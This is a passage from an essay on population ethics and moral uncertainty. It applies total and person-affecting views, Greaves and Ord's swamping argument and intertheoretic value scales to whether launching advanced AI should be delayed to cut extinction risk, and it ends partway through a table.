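At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries of human life, and at 0.1% it is worth 999. Halving the risk for the current century alone has the same value whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%, because the larger reduction protects a shorter future.

Applying this model to the ten-year example, with seven billion people living in each century after a successful launch, gives the following values for the one-point reduction in launch risk:

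| Risk per century after launch | Expected future, in life-years | Gain from waiting, in life-years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.8 × 10^12 | 2.8 × 10^10 |
| 1% | 6.9 × 10^13 | 6.9 × 10^11 |
| 0.1% | 7 × 10^14 | 7 × 10^12 |
| 0.01% | 7 × 10^15 | 7 × 10^13 |

People alive today lose between 6.5 × 10^11 and 2.2 × 10^12 life-years from the wait, depending on how many die before the launch. If that loss counts in full, the total view favors waiting only when the later risk is below roughly 1% a century, or 0.3% on the higher estimate of the loss. At 20% a century it favors speed, even after allowing for the fact that nobody could expect to live 1,400 years in such a dangerous world. The small future corresponds to the last row, where the risk is no higher than Ord's estimate for natural disasters alone, so it assumes that humanity has almost eliminated the dangers it creates for itself.

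Thorstad also tries versions in which later centuries are more valuable because humanity grows or spreads through space. Growth makes reducing risk more valuable, but that value is still much lower when risk is high. If the value of a century rises with the square of the number of centuries that have passed, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 50,000 present-day centuries when the risk is 0.2%, but fewer than five when it is 20%.

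The main way to avoid this conclusion is the *time of perils* hypothesis, which holds that risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level. Thorstad accepts that it could make safety enormously valuable, but only if the dangerous period is short. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% afterward, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human life. If the danger lasts for 50 centuries, the same cut is worth about a tenth of a century. He compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day, who has good reason to put a lot of effort into surviving if the danger will last only a weekend, but might as well enjoy the time left if it will last a year, since death is then almost certain.

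Thorstad thinks the usual arguments that the period of danger will be short are weak. People might become wiser, but nobody has explained how that would cut the risk by a factor of hundreds or thousands. Richer societies might spend more on safety, but new technology creates much of the danger and safety technology can add to it. A method for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also steer them toward it. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and volcanoes, but a hostile superintelligence or an engineered disease could follow people to Mars.

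Carl Shulman is more optimistic. In a passage quoted in *Time of perils*, another entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, he argues that the risk will probably approach zero within a few centuries if civilization survives, partly because wealth and technology will make people immune to natural disasters. That reason does little to weaken Thorstad's argument, because natural disasters are such a small part of the risk in Ord's figures.

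A better reply is that AI itself might end the danger, for example by giving control to a single authority able to manage every other risk. Thorstad mentions this in a footnote but leaves it aside as too large a question for the paper. This possibility matters most for the pace of AI, because people who expect AI to be powerful enough to stop aging have reason to think it might also prevent pandemics and wars.

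The case for waiting doesn't require certainty that the danger will end. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk per century falls to 0.01% after launch and a 90% chance that it stays at 20%. The expected future is then about 7 × 10^14 life-years, and the gain from waiting is still about three times the higher estimate of the loss. With the large future, even a one-in-a-million chance of lasting safety would make waiting worth 10^17 life-years. But this argument relies on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous payoff, which some philosophers condemn as fanaticism, and it would be much weaker if there were a limit to how valuable the future could be.

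Relying on AI to end the danger also strengthens the case against waiting. If a successful launch would end all other risks, humanity can expect a long future, but each year of delay prolongs its exposure to them. If a launch would leave those risks in place, waiting adds no exposure, but the future it protects is much shorter. At a background risk of 0.11% a year, the ten-year wait is the worse choice on the total view in both cases. In the first, the added exposure slightly outweighs the benefit of a safer launch. In the second, humanity can expect to last only about 900 years. With seven billion people alive at a time, the safer launch then gains about 6 × 10^10 life-years, which is less than people alive today lose by waiting.

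## Why the total view prevails as the future population grows

People alive today can lose only so much from a delay, because there are eight billion of them and each has a limited number of years at stake. On the total view, the loss from extinction has no such limit, because every extra good life the future might hold adds to it. Greaves and Ord used this difference in 2017 to show that someone who maximizes expected moral value and gives the total view any credence above zero will side with it once the possible future population is large enough. This holds even if every rival theory on their list supports the opposite choice.

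### Six ways to value a population

Greaves and Ord looked for every theory that philosophers had defended and that was precise enough to write as a formula. In the table, *n* is the number of people who ever live and *a* is their average lifetime well-being.

| Theory | Value of an outcome | Stakes as the future grows |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | *a* × *n* | Grow without limit |
| Average view | *a* | Limited by the gap between averages |
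| Variable value I | *a* × *g*(*n*) | Level off |
| Variable value II | *f*(*a*) × *g*(*n*) | Level off |
| Presentism | *a* × *n*, counting only past and present people | Stay fixed |
| Necessitarianism | *a* × *n*, counting only people who exist under every option | Stay fixed |

The two variable-value theories come from the philosopher Thomas Hurka. In both, extra happy people make the world better, but each adds less than the one before. The function *g* rises with population but never passes a ceiling. If the ceiling is one trillion, a future of 10^23 people with an average well-being of 50 is worth just under 50 trillion on the first theory, and doubling its population adds almost nothing. In the second theory, the function *f* gives less weight to a rise in the average when the average is already high.

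The result also holds for the version of each theory that gives extra weight to people who are badly off. This version replaces the ordinary average with one that low scores pull down further.

### A benefit now against a risk of extinction

In the scenario closest to the choice about AI, an action would make the present generation slightly better off but might cause extinction. There are three possibilities:

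- People play safe. The present generation keeps its usual well-being, and a future population follows.
- People take the risk and get away with it. The present generation gains a benefit, and the same future population follows.
- People take the risk and it goes wrong. The present generation still gets the benefit, but nobody lives afterward.

Let *b* be the total benefit to the present generation, *p* the probability that the risk goes wrong, and *W* the total well-being of the possible future people. On the total view, playing safe is better by *pW* − *b*, which grows without limit as *W* grows. On presentism and necessitarianism, taking the risk is better by *b*, however many future people there might be.

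The average view can favor either safety or risk, depending on how well off future people would be. Suppose the risky action raises the present generation's well-being from 50 to 51, the chance of extinction is 1%, and people of the past can be ignored. If a huge future population would have a well-being of 60, extinction would lower the average, so the average view favors safety. If their well-being would be 40, it favors the risk, but by only about 0.11 points, and a larger population hardly changes that figure. Greaves and Ord assume that future people will be better off than present people. For a large enough future population, the average and variable-value views then favor safety too, and only the person-affecting views oppose it.

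Now take someone with credence *c* in the total view and the rest in presentism. Let *k* be the exchange rate between the theories, meaning how much one unit of value on the total view counts against one unit on presentism. Playing safe has the higher expected moral value when

*c* × *k* × (*pW* − *b*) > (1 − *c*) × *b*

or, rearranged,

*W* > (*b* / *p*) × [1 + (1 − *c*) / (*ck*)]

For any credence above zero and any fixed exchange rate, the right-hand side is finite, so a large enough future population always exceeds it. Adding more rival views from the table doesn't change this, because the sum of a few limited stakes is also limited.

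A low credence in the total view, an unfavorable exchange rate, or a small effect on the risk raises the threshold but cannot remove it. If the action raised the chance of extinction by one in a billion instead of one in a hundred, the future population would have to be ten million times larger. Greaves and Ord also show that once the verdict favors safety, a larger future population cannot reverse it, because each increase strengthens the case for safety.

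The same pattern appears when present people have to pay to settle other planets. Their cost is fixed, while the gain under the total view rises with the number of settlements.

When the choice is whether to add one person to a population, the total view prevails for a different reason: less is at stake on the average view as the population grows. Adding someone with a well-being of 25 is worth 25 points on the total view, whatever the population's size. On the average view, adding that person to four people at 50 lowers the average by five points, but adding them to eight billion people at 50 lowers it by only about three billionths of a point.

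Someone who divides credence between the total and average views is more likely to side with the average view when the population is small and with the total view when it is large. This is the opposite of the common intuition that adding a person with a below-average life improves a small population but makes a large one worse. Hurka designed the variable-value theories partly to capture that intuition.

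### The same structure in the choice about AI

Launching AI now is taking the risk, and waiting is playing safe. In the ten-year example, *b* is the 2.2 × 10^12 life-years that people alive today gain from an early launch, and *p* is the one percentage point it adds to extinction risk. The total view favors waiting if the future holds more than 2.2 × 10^14 life-years, and the advantage of waiting grows with every additional life.

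The two cases differ in some details. A failed launch also kills the present generation, whereas in Greaves and Ord's scenario the present generation keeps its benefit. This doesn't affect the argument, because the 2.2 × 10^12 life-years already account for deaths in a failed launch. Waiting also leaves a 4% risk instead of none, but only the difference between the two risks matters. The launch date also affects which people are born, which doesn't matter on the total view or presentism but does on some other person-affecting views.

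The result holds whether the total view favors caution or speed. The total view would favor speed if AI successors would create more well-being than humans, a possibility Barnett raised. With a large enough future population, a small credence in the total view would then be enough to recommend launching immediately, even if waiting 9.4 years would add about 210 years to the life expectancy of people alive today.

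### What the proof assumes

The proof applies to people who maximize expected moral value, and some readers may see the result as a reason not to maximize it. The proof also covers only theories that specify how much better one outcome is than another. These theories must rank every pair of outcomes, and their rankings must not be circular, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Greaves and Ord call this a serious restriction because it excludes several well-known person-affecting views.

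They also leave out "actualist" theories, on which the value of an outcome can depend on which outcome actually happens. They say including these theories would complicate the analysis without changing the general result.

The theories must also be comparable, with an exchange rate that stays the same as the population grows. *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen, 2023) treats this condition as a bigger concession than it looks. One proposal sets the exchange rate separately for each decision, so that every theory's values vary equally across the options. When there are only two options, each theory has the same amount at stake, however many people the future might hold. In the formula above, *k* falls as *W* rises, so the total view gains no advantage from the size of the future.

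### Critical levels

In the extinction scenario, a theory can avoid being outweighed by the total view only if it favors the risky action by an amount that also grows without limit. Greaves and Ord give the example of the "Reverse Total View", which nobody believes and which assigns every outcome the negative of its value under the total view. They doubt that any serious theory meets the condition, with one partial exception.

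*Critical-level* views are the exception. On these views, a new life improves the world only if its well-being is above some level α, and a life worth living but below α makes the world worse. The value of an outcome is (*a* − α) × *n*, where *a* is average well-being and *n* is the number of people. The total view is the special case in which α is zero. Supporters of a positive α often want to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, and a positive α does this by giving a vast population of lives barely worth living negative value.

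If someone has credence in several critical-level views on the same scale, they merge into one. Greaves and Ord take a person with 40% credence in the total view and 10% in a view with critical level α. For a life at well-being *w*, these contribute

0.4 × *w* + 0.1 × (*w* − α) = 0.5 × (*w* − α/5)

This is the same as 50% credence in a single view with a critical level of α/5. Strictly speaking, this merged view, rather than the total view itself, outweighs the others.

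This difference can change which action is better. If the higher level, α, is 50, the merged level is 10. A future population with a welfare level of 8 has positive value on the total view, but on the merged view each such life makes the world worse. The larger that population is, the stronger the case for the risky action. This happens even though the person thinks the total view is four times as likely as the view with the higher level. Greaves and Ord think this will seldom matter in practice, because it is reasonable to expect future people to live well above the merged level.

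Mogensen is less reassured. He knows of no plausible view of this kind with a critical level below zero, so uncertainty can only raise the merged level above the total view's zero. He also argues that a level high enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion would probably exceed the lifetime well-being of most animals, and possibly of many people alive now.

Future digital minds might also fall below the critical level. Mogensen discusses the economist Robin Hanson's prediction of an economy run mainly by computer copies of human minds, many of them created for a single task and lasting only minutes or hours. Even if every minute were pleasant, such a short life would contain little total well-being. A future that looks very good on the total view could therefore be a catastrophe on a critical-level view. This is a problem for arguments that use huge numbers of digital minds to show how much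 extinction would destroy, since the number of lives doesn't determine whether they count for or against survival.

### Views that give suffering more weight

Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, challenges the claim that only critical-level views can compete with the total view. He points to views that treat creating an unhappy life as worse than creating an equally happy life is good. If a happy life counts only a tenth as much as an equally unhappy one, a future has positive value only if its happy lives contain more than ten times as much well-being as its unhappy lives contain suffering. Doubling the population doubles the value on both this view and the total view, so population growth alone cannot make either one swamp the other.

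One of his futures contains 10^21 happy lives and half as many equally unhappy ones. In units where all the happy lives together are worth 1, this future is worth 0.5 on the total view. If the rival view gives suffering the same weight as the total view does but happiness a tenth of the weight, the future is worth −0.4. If the rival view instead gives happiness the same weight and suffering ten times the weight, the future is worth −4. Both versions weight suffering ten times as heavily as happiness, so they rank all outcomes the same way.

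For someone with equal credence in the total view and the rival, the average is +0.05 in the first case and −1.75 in the second, so whether it favors survival or extinction depends on the exchange rate. A future a million times larger would multiply both averages by a million without changing either sign.

On the most extreme views of this kind, future suffering counts and future happiness has no weight. Suppose one future life in a hundred is as bad as each of the other 99 is good. For every hundred lives, the net value is a gain of 98 on the total view and a loss of 1 on the suffering-only view. If suffering has the same weight on both views, the total view prevails only when credence in it is more than 1/98 of the credence in its rival. At 0.5% credence in the total view and 99.5% in the rival, extinction comes out better than survival, however large the future population is. Non-zero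 credence in the total view is therefore not always enough for it to prevail when such a rival also has some credence.

In the ten-year example, a suffering-only view would favor waiting if a failed launch led to more suffering than a successful one. The view also seems to give two reasons to launch now, because an early launch benefits people alive today and a higher risk of extinction means fewer miserable human lives later. But human extinction wouldn't end suffering, as Mogensen points out about negative utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the least suffering. Animals would still suffer, and AIs that replaced humanity might suffer too.

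The *procreation asymmetry* is the view that adding bad lives makes an outcome worse but adding good lives is neutral. Not everyone who holds this view has to welcome extinction, although it seems to favor extinction because any long future will contain some bad lives and the good ones appear not to offset them.

Mogensen rejects this inference with an example. In one outcome, Afryea lives alone at a well-being of 5. In another, Beom-seok and Csaba also exist, both at 1. In a third, Beom-seok is at −1 and Csaba is at 5. The third is plausibly better than the second, because Csaba gains more than Beom-seok loses. The first is not better than the second, because the second only adds good lives to the first. So the first can't be better than the third either, even though the third adds a bad life along with a good one.

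On this reading, good lives can cancel out bad ones without making the world better. The view leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked, so the proof does not apply to it. Mogensen warns that the same cancellation can weaken the case for human survival, because adding good lives may also neutralize other benefits of continuing the human race.

In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer (2024) asks only which acts are permissible, not which outcomes are better. On his view, the suffering in a future person's life gives others a reason that can require them not to create that person, even if the person would have 60 happy years and six months of suffering. The person's happiness gives them a reason that can permit creating the person but never require it. If such reasons add up across people, both kinds grow with the population, but future happiness still never creates a duty to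 prevent extinction. Because Pummer makes no claim about the value of outcomes, a sum of expected moral values cannot simply include his view.

### Views that compare different future people

Under some person-affecting views, the stakes are unlimited because it matters how well future people live, whoever they turn out to be. Under presentism, it doesn't matter whether the future contains flourishing people or an equal number of different people with much worse lives. Many philosophers find that unacceptable and have developed *wide* person-affecting views to avoid it.

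Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, gives a precise version. To compare two options, it adds up three things:

1. The difference in total well-being for people who exist under both options.
2. The difference in well-being between the other people, matching equal numbers from each option and using the average for each group.
3. The well-being of any surplus people in the larger group, but only if their lives are bad on average.

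When outcomes are uncertain, the view uses expected numbers of people and expected total well-being. In a choice between extinction and a good future, all the future people are surplus, so their happiness adds nothing. In a choice between two equally large futures, every life in one is matched with a life in the other, and the difference in value can be enormous.

Thomas illustrates this with a status quo that will probably lead to a great future of 10^20 flourishing lives. It has small, equal chances of leading instead to extinction or to a drab future, with just as many people but lives that are barely worth living on average. The present generation can make the same sacrifice to replace either extinction or the drab future with a great future. Thomas chooses the numbers so that, on the total view, either sacrifice is better than doing nothing. On the wide view, making the sacrifice to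 prevent extinction is worse than doing nothing, but making it to prevent the drab future is much better.

In a softer version, the happiness of surplus people can justify sacrifices by the present generation without requiring them, so making sacrifices to prevent extinction is allowed but not obligatory. In a talk on the same work, Thomas noted that a great many views of this general kind would require sacrifices today to make bad future lives fewer and less bad.

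In the ten-year example, the stricter version favors launching now if waiting only makes survival more likely. But waiting might also improve the lives of future people, for instance by giving society time to set better rules for AI. In the small future, an average improvement of about one part in 3,000 would outweigh the whole loss to people alive today, and in the large future one part in four trillion would be enough. If waiting instead made future lives worse by the same fraction, perhaps by helping a repressive government gain lasting control of AI, it would add an equal loss to the case against delay.

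Someone can therefore reject the total view and still find that the far future dominates the decision. *Beyond Existential Risk*, an article from the research organization Forethought, argues that a wide variety of moral views lead to strong longtermism without the total view. Strong longtermism is roughly the view that effects on the far future matter most in today's important decisions. The article also argues that many ways of improving the future could be worth as much as lowering the risk of extinction.

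### How large is large enough

For the theories in the table, the proof shows that some population is large enough for the total view to prevail, but not that humanity's actual future could be that large. The required size depends on the credence and the exchange rate, and both can be extremely unfavorable to the total view.

Suppose someone gives the total view a credence of one in a million and thinks a unit of value on it counts for only a millionth as much as a unit on presentism. By the formula above, waiting wins in the ten-year example only if the future would hold more than about 2.2 × 10^26 life-years. The large future has 10^25, which is too small by a factor of about 22, so this person should launch now. Waiting would win easily if the future held the 10^32 life-years of a supercluster settled for a billion years.

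Few people would choose such an extreme exchange rate. Greaves and Ord give an example with a much more natural rate, in which a credence of about 1% is enough. But the proof works for any fixed rate and gives no reason to prefer one over another. If the future is limited in size, the choice of rate can determine whether the total view prevails.

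## Setting a common scale from what the two views agree on

The exchange rate *k* between the total view and a person-affecting view has so far been arbitrary. Philosophers call the task of justifying a choice of *k* the problem of intertheoretic comparisons.

### Why the sum needs a scale

Multiplying all of a theory's values by the same positive number doesn't change its recommendations, because the ranking of outcomes and the ratios between differences in value stay the same. But it can completely change the sum across theories. Greaves and Ord show this with the populations of four and sixteen people used earlier to illustrate the total view.

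| | Population A | Population B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 200 | 400 | +200 |
| Average view | 50 | 25 | −25 |
| Average view, multiplied by a million | 50 million | 25 million | −25 million |

If someone has equal credence in the two views, B is better by ½ × 200 − ½ × 25 = 87.5 using the first two rows. If the third row replaces the second, A is better by about 12.5 million. The second and third rows both represent the average view, and someone who fully believed it would make the same choices with either, so something other than rankings and ratios has to set the scale.

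### Equating a year of life

Common-ground scaling sets the common scale at a point where the theories agree. Ross (2006, *Rejecting ethical deflationism*) and Sepielli (2009, *What to do when you don't know what to do*) proposed versions of this. Sepielli starts with three options whose differences in value have the same ratio on both theories. Suppose a doctor can give a living patient 10, 20 or 40 more years, with no effect on anyone else. On both the total view and the person-affecting view, going from 20 years to 40 is worth twice as much as going from 10 to 20. The method then treats each gain as equally large on both views, so a year of life for a living person has the same value on both.

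Greaves and Ord find this a natural way to compare the total view with presentism, since the two seem to agree about what is valuable and disagree only about whose lives have that value. MacAskill and colleagues give the analogy of two utilitarians who treat humans exactly alike, but only one of whom also counts animals. It would be odd to conclude that these two disagree about the value of saving a human.

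Once a year of life is worth the same on both views, expected choiceworthiness takes a simple form. If *c* is the credence in the total view, and the rest is in the person-affecting view, an option's score is

(life-years of people alive now) + *c* × (life-years of future people)

A year of life for someone alive today counts in full because it has value on both views, while a year for a future person counts only in proportion to the credence that future people matter. Moral doubt therefore works like a flat discount on future lives. The discount is 50% for someone evenly split between the views and 99% for someone who gives the total view a 1% chance.

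This step creates the imbalance in the ten-year example. If we wait, people alive today lose 2.2 × 10^12 life-years, and future people gain 7 × 10^13 in the small future and 10^23 in the large one. Without a common scale, we can't say that either view has more at stake. With a year of life as the unit, the total view has about 31 times as much at stake in the small future and about 45 billion times as much in the large one. Even a flat discount of 99% would leave the ratio in the large future at about 450 million.

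### Agreeing for the same reasons

A serious flaw in Sepielli's method is that two theories can agree on proportions in several cases, and each case can give a different scale. MacAskill and colleagues show this with utilitarianism and a form of prioritarianism on which the value of a life is the square root of its length. Extending someone's life from 16 years to 25 is worth 9 on utilitarianism and 1 on prioritarianism. Extending a life from 64 years to 73 is worth 9 on utilitarianism and about 0.54 on prioritarianism. In each case, both theories value saving two such people twice as much as saving one, so the method applies. But the first case makes one prioritarian unit equal to 9 utilitarian units, and the second makes it equal to about 16.5. Sepielli later gave up the method because of contradictions like this.

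The flaw also affects the comparison between the total view and the person-affecting view. Imagine three policies. The first gives no one extra years, the second gives 1 million to people alive now and 100 million to future people, and the third gives each group twice as many as the second. The policies are evenly spaced on both views, so the method would equate a step of 1 million years on the person-affecting view with a step of 101 million on the total view. That contradicts the doctor's case and shrinks the total view's stakes by a factor of 101. Someone with equal credence in the two views would then launch now in the small future.

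The doctor's case is clearly the better guide, but not because the proportions match, since they also match in the policy case. Tarsney offers a better reason in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*. He imagines Clara, who is sure that pleasure is valuable but unsure whether beauty is. None of her doubts concern pleasure, so a unit of pleasure can have the same value on all the theories she takes seriously, and beauty counts in proportion to her credence that it matters. In the ten-year example, the lives of people alive today correspond to pleasure and future lives to beauty. The policy case mixes the two, so it's the wrong case for setting the scale.

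Tarsney adds the condition that there must be reason to think that what both views value is equally valuable on each. Clara might believe that pleasure has objective value if it is the only good, but that otherwise morality comes down to whatever people care about. Pleasure would be valuable either way, but there would be no obvious reason to think it equally valuable. Someone could have similarly divided beliefs about future generations. They might accept the total view if well-being is good in itself, and otherwise think that morality consists of what people owe each other, so that nobody can wrong a person by failing to create them. Both views support giving a sick patient another year, but for different reasons, so this person would need a further assumption to treat that year as equally valuable on both.

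### Could people alive today matter more?

A person-affecting view might therefore put a higher value on living people than the total view does. MacAskill and colleagues call one theory an *amplified* version of another if it has the same rankings and proportions but every difference in value is larger. Someone certain of either version would make the same choices, so amplification can matter only to people who are unsure which moral theory is right.

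The main example is Sophie, who thinks the well-being of her family and friends matters more than that of strangers because her relationships add to its value. She then becomes convinced that everyone counts equally. She might decide that relationships add nothing, in which case her family matters less than she thought. Or she might decide that she has a morally important relationship with every human being, in which case strangers matter more than she thought. Either way, she becomes a utilitarian with the same ranking of options. But if she thinks of everyone as family, she has two reasons not to kill a stranger instead of one, and more is at stake in everything she does. If she also has 80% credence in a non-utilitarian theory, her utilitarian view will then determine her choices more often than it would if she thought relationships added nothing.

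The person-affecting view can be amplified in a similar way. Suppose someone counts all lives, present and future, but gives people alive now five times the weight because they share a society and depend on each other. If this person stops counting future people and changes nothing else, a year of life for a living person keeps its extra weight, and *k* (the weight of a unit on the total view relative to one on the person-affecting view) is one fifth. Someone who starts with the total view and comes to doubt that future people count has no such reason to value anyone's life more. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that people should change their beliefs as little as possible in response to a new argument, which for this second person supports giving a year of life the same value on both views.

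The total view can also be amplified. A person who feels a special bond with everyone alive might extend it to everyone who will ever live, as Sophie does with strangers. The value of a year would then rise on both views, and the original imbalance would return.

### What makes a scale correct

If amplified theories are possible, something has to distinguish them from the originals. MacAskill and colleagues propose a universal scale, on which every option has a definite amount of choiceworthiness, much as an object has a definite mass. Philosophers who think that facts about mass are only facts about how objects compare have trouble explaining how a world in which everything was twice as heavy would differ from this one. If mass is instead a property that each object has in itself, the difference is that each object has twice as much of it. Likewise, if choiceworthiness is a property that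 each option has in itself, two theories can agree on every ratio and still disagree about the amounts.

This explains what a comparison would mean, but not how to find the right one. The authors accept that people have to judge which versions of a theory are plausible much as they judge other moral questions, using intuitions about cases and more general arguments. The proposal also requires that some moral properties exist independently of anyone's opinion, which many people doubt.

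Ross suggested working backward from choices to the scale. On his account, the claim that choosing between a veal cutlet and a veggie wrap matters 100 times as much on Peter Singer's theory as on traditional morality means, roughly, that a person who gives Singer's theory more than a 1% chance should order the wrap. In the ten-year example, someone who is evenly split between the views and judges waiting and launching equally good in the small future has implicitly valued a living person's year about 31 times as highly on the person-affecting view as on the total view. MacAskill and colleagues object that this gets the explanation backward, because people first consider how much is at stake on each theory and then judge such choices.

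*Maximising Expected Value Under Axiological Uncertainty* (Riedener 2015) argues that theories can generally be compared, although some plausible ones may not be precisely comparable. Riedener has since defended *constructivism*, the view that a comparison is the result of ideal deliberation, following norms of good reasoning, about what a morally uncertain person ought to do. One of his examples compares the reasons to create new people on total utilitarianism with the reasons to benefit an existing person on a person-affecting view. Constructivism doesn't need a universal scale independent of the people making decisions, but it ties the comparison to facts about those people, so two governments with the same credences and evidence about AI might be right to use different scales.

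Greaves and Ord also mention subjectivism, a more permissive position on which each person has to settle on a scale, but many scales are reasonable and no rule determines which to choose. On this position, two reasonable people with equal credence in both views could disagree about whether to wait in the small future.

### The skeptics

Edward Gracely has argued that the problem has no solution for any theories, and John Broome has argued the same for almost all theories. Broome may have changed his mind, since MacAskill and colleagues cite a 2013 private communication in which he endorsed an account like Ross's.

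Hedden's *Does MITE Make Right?* illustrates the skeptical case with a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If one unit of total happiness on the total view counts the same as one unit of average happiness on the average view, the policy ranks higher than the status quo unless the decision-maker is more than 99.9999999916% confident in the average view. Hedden calls this result crazy. Giving the average view more weight only changes the population size at which the total view dominates, and any choice of that size seems arbitrary to him.

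Hedden also rejects Ross's approach because it assumes the judgments that a theory of moral uncertainty should provide. The approach could still make a person's judgments consistent with each other, but Hedden has few firm intuitions about what morally uncertain people should do and suspects the same is true of most readers. He seems right about the ten-year example, which few people could judge without first asking how much is at stake.

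His population example is a weaker objection to comparing the total view with a person-affecting view. The average and total views agree when comparing worlds with one person and when comparing worlds with two, but these two sets of comparisons give different scales. In choices that affect only people alive now, presentism and the total view agree on every difference in life-years, so the scale is the same whether the choice affects one person or eight billion. Tarsney argues that a few clear cases like this are enough to show that the problem doesn't rule out weighing theories in general, even if some pairs can never be compared.

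MacAskill and colleagues point out that people compare moral outlooks all the time, as when they say that Laura used to think stealing from big corporations was only mildly wrong but now thinks it's outrageous. They also deny that swamping is evidence against a scale. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Until physicists did the calculations, that possibility outweighed everything else in the decision, but this was no reason to think the end of the world would be less bad. The comparison shows that a theory's stakes aren't too high just because they decide the matter, but it gives no positive reason to equate a year of life on the two views.

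### How far the scale would have to shift

*G* is the gain to future people from waiting, and *L* is the loss to people alive today. Someone with equal credence in the two views would value waiting and launching equally if a year of life for someone alive today were worth (*G* − *L*) / *L* times as much on the person-affecting view as on the total view. The table gives this multiplier for three estimates of *L*.

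| Loss to people alive today, in life-years | Small future | Large future |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 × 10^12 (the model's death rate) | 31 | 45 billion |
| 6.5 × 10^11 (the actual death rate) | 107 | 150 billion |
| 2.6 × 10^10 (AI adds only 20 years of life) | 2,700 | 3.8 trillion |

A multiplier of 31 is high but not absurd. Many parents would do more for their own child than for 31 strangers. But the extra weight here would have to apply to all eight billion people alive, nearly all of them strangers, and it would have to come from something the total view leaves out. If we use the actual death rate instead, the multiplier has to be above 100.

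The large future has no comparable explanation. With a multiplier of 45 billion, someone evenly split between the views would give up about 450 million future lives of 100 years each to give one living person one more year. MacAskill and colleagues think a form of prioritarianism is clearly implausible if it values a year of healthy life for a typical person in a rich country a million times as much as utilitarianism does. The multiplier needed here is 45,000 times as large as that million.

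An imprecise comparison, of the kind Riedener allows, might therefore settle the large-future case but not the small-future one. Suppose we can say only that a year of a living person's life is worth between 1 and 1,000 times as much on the person-affecting view. In the small future, waiting is better at the low end of that range and launching is better at the high end. In the large future, waiting is better across the whole range.

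### Uncertainty about the scale

MacAskill and colleagues suggest that someone unsure of the scale should divide their credence among differently amplified versions of each theory. Only the average multiplier of these versions matters in the sum, and the largest multipliers dominate that average. Suppose someone is 99% sure that a year of life is worth the same on both views, and gives a 1% chance to a version of the person-affecting view amplified 3,100 times. The average multiplier is then about 32, just enough to favor launching now in the small future. In the large future, favoring launch now would take a 1% chance of a multiplier of about 4.5 trillion. Both cases are another form of swamping, in which an improbable scale decides the matter instead of an improbable theory.

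Greaves and Ord call versions like these "hysterical" and think it reasonable to give them very low credence. But the average stays finite only if the credence falls faster than the multiplier rises. If each version has ten times the multiplier of the one before and a tenth of the credence, each adds the same amount to the average, so the average has no upper limit.

The average can also depend on which view supplies the unit, so the same beliefs can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose someone thinks a year of a living person's life is equally likely to be worth 1,000 times as much or a thousandth as much on the person-affecting view as on the total view. The person-affecting view's average multiplier is about 500 in the total view's units, which favors launching now in the small future. But the total view's average multiplier is also about 500 in the person-affecting view's units, which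 favors waiting by an enormous margin.

A universal scale removes this contradiction, because each view's level of amplification is then independent of the other's. If each view is equally likely to be at level 1 or level 1,000, both average 500.5 and the averages cancel. The total view again has 31 times as much at stake in the small future and 45 billion times as much in the large one, just as it would if there were no doubt about the scale.

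## How little credence in the total view is enough to favour delay

If a year of life for someone alive today is worth the same on both views, a person who is unsure between them can calculate how much credence in the total view justifies a delay. Let *L* be the life-years that people alive today lose by waiting, Δ*p* the reduction in extinction risk, and *V* the number of future life-years that extinction would prevent. On the person-affecting view, waiting is worth −*L*. On the total view it is worth Δ*p* × *V* − *L*, since people alive today count there too. For someone with credence *c* in the total view and the rest in the person-affecting view, waiting is worth

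*c* × (Δ*p* × *V* − *L*) − (1 − *c*) × *L* = *c* × Δ*p* × *V* − *L*

This is positive when *c* is greater than

*L* / (Δ*p* × *V*)

which is the break-even credence. If it comes out above 100%, launching is better even for someone certain of the total view. If people alive today gain from the wait, *L* is negative and no credence in the total view is needed.

Since doubt about the total view works like a flat discount on future lives, the formula also covers people who are certain of their moral view but care only a little about future generations. Views that give future lives partial weight count in proportion to the credence in them, so a person with 1% credence in the total view and 20% in a view that gives future lives a tenth of full weight should treat a future year as worth 3% of a present one.

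### Greaves and Ord's 1%

Greaves and Ord consider a case in which people alive today can give up 0.1% of their lifetime well-being to lower the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. For someone who lives 100 years, that sacrifice is like losing about five weeks of life. The case assumes the small future, which contains 7 × 10^13 people.

For a present generation of 7 billion, the sacrifice is equivalent to losing 7 million lives. The reduction in risk saves 700 million future lives on average. The sacrifice therefore has a net gain of 693 million lives on the total view and a loss of 7 million on the person-affecting view. Because the gain is 99 times the loss, the two balance at a 1% credence in the total view.

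Their calculation for space settlement gives a much lower figure. They suppose that humanity could settle 100,000 planets, about one in a million of those in the galaxy. Each colony would last 200,000 years, with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life. In return, people on Earth would accept a 10% lower quality of life for a century. The colonies would add as much well-being as a billion years of life on Earth, while people on Earth would lose the equivalent of ten years of it, so a credence of about one in 100 million is enough. With only ten colonies lasting 1,000 years each, a credence of 2% would be enough.

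Greaves and Ord conclude that, on this scale, the total view is moderately likely to overpower person-affecting views in practice. But in both calculations the present generation gives up fairly little, and neither includes a technology that might let people alive today live for centuries.

### The ten-year example

In the small future, dividing the loss of 2.2 × 10^12 life-years by the gain of 7 × 10^13 gives a break-even credence of about 3.1%. In the large future, the break-even credence is about 2.2 × 10^−11, or one in 45 billion.

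The small-future figure is three times Greaves and Ord's, even though the cut in risk is a thousand times larger, because each person alive today loses 274 years on average instead of five weeks. If they lost only five weeks, a credence of 0.001% would be enough to favour delay. Someone with 2% credence in the total view should make the sacrifice in Greaves and Ord's case but launch immediately in the ten-year example.

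The table gives the break-even credence in the small future for other delays and other cuts in risk, assuming a starting risk of 5% and the death rate in Bostrom's basic model. "Any" means that people alive today also gain from waiting.

| Delay | Cut in extinction risk | AI adds 20 years of life | AI adds 1,360 years of life |
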